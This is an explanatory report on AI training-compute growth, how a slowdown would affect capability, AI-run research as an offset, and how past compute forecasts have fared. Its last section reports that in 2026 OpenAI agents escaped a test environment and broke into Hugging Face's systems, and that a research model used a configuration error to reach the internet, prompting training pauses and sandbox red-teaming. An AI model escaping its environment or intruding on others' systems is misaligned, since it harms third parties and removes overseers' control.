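Developers use most of their R&D compute for experiments, so a general slowdown would affect the search for better methods as well as final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues modelled this with two equations:

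time horizon = F(efficiency × training compute)

yearly improvement in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × experiment compute^λ

The constant β sets how much harder further improvements are to find as efficiency rises, and λ sets how much extra experiment compute helps. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together and F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

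The team applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, reported by The Information in September 2025, which implied that compute growth would slow from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years instead of four. If returns to compute also diminished slightly, as the team's data weakly suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon would grow from two years to seven.

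These dates are illustrative. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, and the seven-month doubling time behind the forecast now looks too slow. The faster pace is also a problem for the theory that horizons grow strictly in proportion to compute. Under that theory, horizon growth should have sped up in 2024 only if compute growth did too, but the team treats OpenAI's compute growth as constant from 2018 to 2025.

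The model also assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better methods. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year.

Nobody has established how well more research labour can replace experiment compute. The one attempt to estimate this from developers' spending was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

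### AI-run research as an offset

AI systems could supply far more research labour than companies can hire, and might then find better methods fast enough to make up for slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen, while Cunningham and colleagues study the possibility directly.

They ask when AI would make its own progress speed up with no growth in compute or human staff. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better methods. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

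- the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which nobody has measured well
- the number of ECI points gained for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, which they put at 6.5, the same as for compute

One more ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would therefore have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. The team roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. Claude had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when AI gave no clear speed-up, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and concludes that current feedback is too weak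 to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

The conclusion depends on the other two numbers. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 9%, which matches the estimate. But the sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, whose results also imply that an ECI point takes more compute than Cunningham and colleagues assume. With both of Ho and colleagues' figures, the threshold is about 18%.

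AI appears to be doing more of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a Claude model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much faster models improved as a result.

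A direct test by METR was less encouraging. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Earlier entries had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements early, then nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

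AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls by just under half, and the other part then limits further savings.

AI's contribution to research can make up for slower compute growth only if the feedback from capability to research effort gets stronger, because slower compute growth also leaves the AI systems doing the research less capable than they would otherwise be. The feedback doesn't have to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. If each ECI point keeps adding the same percentage to research effort, progress in the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model is faster at any rate of compute growth, but a compute slowdown reduces it by the same proportion as it would without the feedback.

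### From fivefold to twofold growth

If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, compute would cut the reducible loss by 12% a year instead of 25%, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. The effect on capability would depend on how efficiency changes. The table shows the pace at which each measure would settle, taking 14 ECI points a year and a four-month doubling of the time horizon as the present pace.

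| View | Pace compared with now | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps growing 10-fold a year | 77% | 11 | 5.2 months |
| Efficiency keeps growing 6-fold a year | 73% | 10 | 5.5 months |
| Efficiency keeps growing 3-fold a year | 66% | 9 | 6.0 months |
| Efficiency depends on experiment compute and human researchers | 50% | 7 | 8.0 months |
| Efficiency depends on compute alone | 43% | 6 | 9.3 months |
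| AI-run research fully offsets the slowdown | 100% | 14 | 4.0 months |

The fifth row is Whitfill and colleagues' main model, and it also describes a world in which all further efficiency gains appear only at larger scale. The last row requires AI to raise the yearly efficiency gain from 6-fold to 15-fold, since 2 × 15 equals 5 × 6. On a logarithmic scale, methods would have to improve about one and a half times as fast as now, while experiment compute grows more slowly.

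Reasoning models brought a jump in capability without a matching speedup in compute growth, which is evidence against the fifth row. The first three rows probably understate the damage, since better methods depend at least partly on experiments. Without much stronger help from AI, progress would most likely settle to between half and three quarters of its present pace. Slowing that far would take some months, because developers would still be applying methods from earlier experiments to new models.

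## Forecasts of training compute and how they have fared

Forecasters estimate future training compute by extending the past growth rate, by working out how large a run the supply of power, chips and data would allow, or by asking many people and combining their answers. All three methods have produced forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but outsiders can check only some of these forecasts because developers disclose so little.

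### Extending the fivefold trend

The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If the largest run grows by a factor g each year, its compute after t years is

compute = 5 × 10²⁶ × g^t

Epoch AI's central rate is g = 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

| Date | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
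| July 2027 | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| July 2028 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| July 2029 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 6.5 × 10²⁹ |

No run is publicly known to have reached the first row. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The guess assumes that each company used 300 megawatts of its chips for the run, which is enough power for 200,000 H100s. Running that many H100s for three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for the largest models of 2026, but the two estimates are probably not independent.

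If that guess is right, the largest run grew 2.6-fold in the year after Grok 4 and reached about half the trend figure. This result depends heavily on the number format, because at 16 bits the same chips would have done about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, little more than Grok 4 used.

GPT-6 Astra came out two months after the July 2026 date. OpenAI called it the company's largest training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the 100,000 or more GPUs were from the Grace Blackwell generation. That makes the lower estimates based on H100s unlikely, so Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4. At 40% utilization, 100,000 Blackwell chips would need about 290 days at 16-bit precision, or 145 days at 8-bit precision, to reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

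Without the length of the run and the number format, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra reached the trend figure of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It was physically possible, since at Lee's figure of 23 GPT-4-size runs a month, the largest data centre of December 2025 would have needed just over five months.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

A trend line does not explain why growth should continue. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by 2030, assuming that runs last two to nine months.

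| Limit | Supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents and 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range for data is wide because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens under the Chinchilla rule, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of more than 3,000-fold in compute.

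Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would likely be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

Epoch AI reached this conclusion by comparing the power such a run would need with the power one company could get. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

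Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

That is a narrow margin over 6 gigawatts, and it depends on the difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI assumed that other uses would grow 8% a year, the low end of the forecasts it cited. At 11%, the high end, they would take 69 gigawatts, leaving 5.5 for the largest run. But cloud companies could move capacity from other uses to AI if AI paid better, which would give the largest run more power.

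Epoch AI also calculated that a single 5-gigawatt campus could support a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but only if the run lasted more than 300 days, which is longer than the nine months Epoch assumed elsewhere.

The 2024 analysis was based on training compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI now reports fivefold growth, and extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around April 2029. The July 2029 figure in the first table is therefore above the level judged likely to be feasible by 2030 in that analysis.

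Epoch AI has mostly kept this conclusion in its later work. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 6. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again found continued growth feasible. It named three credible reasons growth might depart from the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of the research.

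The limits also depend on how much anyone is willing to spend. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that the US government could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private chips and spent as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That would be nearly eight times the compute that the fivefold trend would give by then.

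Epoch AI has since given more weight to chips as a limit on growth. It still describes the trends on its dashboard as set to continue through 2030, but it warns in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that growth could slow once the leading laboratories hold most of the world's chips.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a numerical forecast of compute, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean estimated that chip efficiency would grow 1.35-fold a year and chip production 1.65-fold, so the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He also expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

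Dean then worked out the size of individual runs. For the one due to finish in February 2026, he assumed a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, of which the leading company had 9% and used 40% of its share for training:

18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100-equivalents

At 30% utilization for about eight months, these would do 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The previous run in the forecast reaches 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, and the next reaches 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. Over those 22 months, the forecast runs grow about fivefold a year, faster than the company's compute, partly because they lengthen from about seven months to eleven.

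### Nesov's training systems

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, started from the hardware built for each generation of models. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he assumed training runs lasting 3.5 months, with 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Year | Training system | Peak FLOP/s | Run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
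| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | A system costing $140 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ |

In Nesov's forecast, peak speed grows about 12-fold every two years, or 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year in training compute gives 25-fold every two years. Most of the difference comes from the length of runs, which Nesov holds constant. Without longer runs, Epoch AI's trend would be about 3.6-fold a year, so the two estimates of how fast the computing power behind a run has grown are close.

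Nesov expects a much sharper slowdown after 2028 because of cost. If the trend continued, a training system would cost $770 billion in 2030, and he thinks nobody will pay that much unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years.

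Dean replied that growth after the slowdown would be closer to 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would fall. At that rate, the same growth would take 17 years. Nesov answered that lower margins are a one-time gain worth at most 2.8 years.

For 2030, Nesov's and Epoch AI's forecasts are within a factor of about two of each other. Growth of 1.4-fold a year for two years from Nesov's 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP implies about 10²⁹ FLOP, half of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI asked what would be technically feasible and left open whether developers would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a training run.

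Nesov's argument about data is a more serious challenge to the 2030 analysis. He cites measurements showing that sparse models need more text per active parameter than dense ones, and suggests that a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 might need 240 tokens per active parameter to make the best use of compute, 12 times the Chinchilla rule. A given amount of text would then support only a twelfth as much compute. The low end of Epoch AI's range for data would fall from 6 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a level the fivefold trend passes in late 2026.

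The figure of 240 is itself an extrapolation, and developers can repeat text or train on video. Still, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also forecasts a shortage. It projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, with less than a quarter of the text the model would need.

### Forecasts that outsiders can grade

In early 2026, the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and found compute growth mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5's training compute, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates conflict with this guess, putting Grok 4's training compute at 2.4 times GPT-4.5's. By either account, the forecast of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 was probably several times too high.

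The next table sets this and other forecasts against what outsiders now know. Most of the outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold | Close |
| Dean: OpenAI's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 900,000 | Close |
| Dean: leading company's compute bill in 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion reported for OpenAI | Hit |
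| Dean: largest run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) | Too high |
| Dean: largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ known (Grok 4) | Probably too high |
| Nesov: training system of 2026 | At least 400,000 Blackwell chips | More than 100,000 used for Astra | Probably late |
| Lee: largest site by the end of 2026 | Over 46 GPT-4-size runs a month | About 74 at Colossus 2 | Hit |
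| Epoch AI: GPT-6 compared with GPT-4.5 | Probably more compute | OpenAI's largest run | Very likely a hit |

Some of these grades need qualification. Dean gives the 2025 compute bill as $12.5 billion in another table, so the exact match is partly luck. The figure for Colossus 2 assumes 40% utilization of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Nesov wrote only that 400,000 chips would be available in 2026, not that one model would use them all. According to PC Gamer, that many are planned for OpenAI's next model.

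In its September 2025 forecast for GPT-6, Epoch AI also predicted that the model would need much more compute than GPT-5. That probably came true as well, given how Astra compares with GPT-4.5.

Forecasts of hardware have been fairly accurate, but forecasts of the largest training run have been too high. Dean was nearly right about the world's chips, OpenAI's share of them and the cost. He overestimated how much of its compute a company would put into one model. He assumed 40%, whereas Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. That difference is large enough to explain most of his error.

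Transformer describes the same choice at OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI could have tried such a run only by giving up many experiments or customers, and it had found cheaper ways to improve its models.

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an older post from the first half of 2024, made a similar mistake. It assumed that GPT-5 would train on 250,000 GPUs drawing 250 megawatts, and GPT-6 on 2.5 million drawing 2.5 gigawatts. If Astra used 100,000 Blackwell chips, they were about as fast as 800,000 of GPT-4's A100s, or a third of the number the post assumed for GPT-6. The post's main claim was that the need for enormous data centres would slow growth after GPT-5. The author cut the probability of this from 33% to 15% after Nesov pointed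 out that developers could spread a run over several sites.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for power now looks cautious. Epoch expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, but the largest AI data centres were already approaching a gigawatt in late 2026. OpenAI alone has forecast more than 10 gigawatts for 2027 across all its sites and uses.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a platform that collects predictions from many people and later scores them, has asked forecasters to predict the most compute used in any training run by various dates. It measures compute in petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). Two of the questions in its *Maximum compute used in AI training* ended at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

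Metaculus shows one set of predictions beside the higher result, with a median of 17,000 and a middle half from 7,700 to 37,300. If these predictions were for that question, the result was 19 times the median, and forecasters badly underestimated growth. If they were for the earlier question, its result was less than twice the median and within the middle half. For a question still open, the middle half runs from 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP, a more than 150-fold range that gives little indication of whether the trend will hold.

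More recent questions can be hard to settle even after their deadlines. On Manifold, where people bet play money, traders in October 2025 gave a 57% chance of a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of that year, according to Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. In February 2026, after the deadline, they still gave it 28%. The market was small, but its traders were right to be unsure, because nobody had published the compute of the newest models.

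RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* uses the same threshold, with a deadline of 1 June 2027. On the fivefold trend, a run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around December 2025, a year and a half before the deadline. The answer will come mainly from Epoch AI's dataset, with estimates from other research organisations as a fallback. Forecasters have to predict disclosure as well as compute, because few closed models after early 2025 have an estimate and the answer could be "no" even if several developers have passed the threshold.

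The same gap affects Epoch AI's forecast of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, which was about 10 in a cautious scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. Nobody outside the companies can now count these models reliably.

### Compute for serving users

Extending a growth trend in training compute means assuming that developers will keep dividing their chips among uses in much the same way. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI power, and described the future split as unclear.

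Dean expected the share of compute used for training runs to fall from 40% to 20% by the end of 2027. In his scenario, that compute moves to experiments, whose share rises from 4% in 2024 to 35%, while the share for customers also falls, from 33% to 13%. Halving the training share halves the compute for the largest run, which is equivalent to losing about five months of growth at the fivefold annual rate.

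The evidence so far is mixed on whether serving users takes compute away from training. Dean put the share of OpenAI's compute used to serve customers at 30% in 2025, when the actual share was half, but Anthropic's share has been falling. More customers also bring in money for larger training runs, so serving more of them does not have to reduce the compute available for training.

### The training pauses of 2026

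Developers can also stop a run on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

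OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, evaluations and other research continued during the pause, so some of the chips stayed in use.

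A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It then fixed the previously unknown flaws that the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models had stopped for 11 days.

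Pauses this short hardly affect a growth trend. If a pause of d days delays every later run by the same amount, the largest run on any given date shrinks by a factor of

5^(d/365)

This factor is 1.06 for two weeks and 1.12 for the two pauses together (25 days). Both effects are far smaller than the error in a typical compute estimate. A six-month pause would leave the largest run at 45% of the trend, but only if every developer with a run of similar size also paused.
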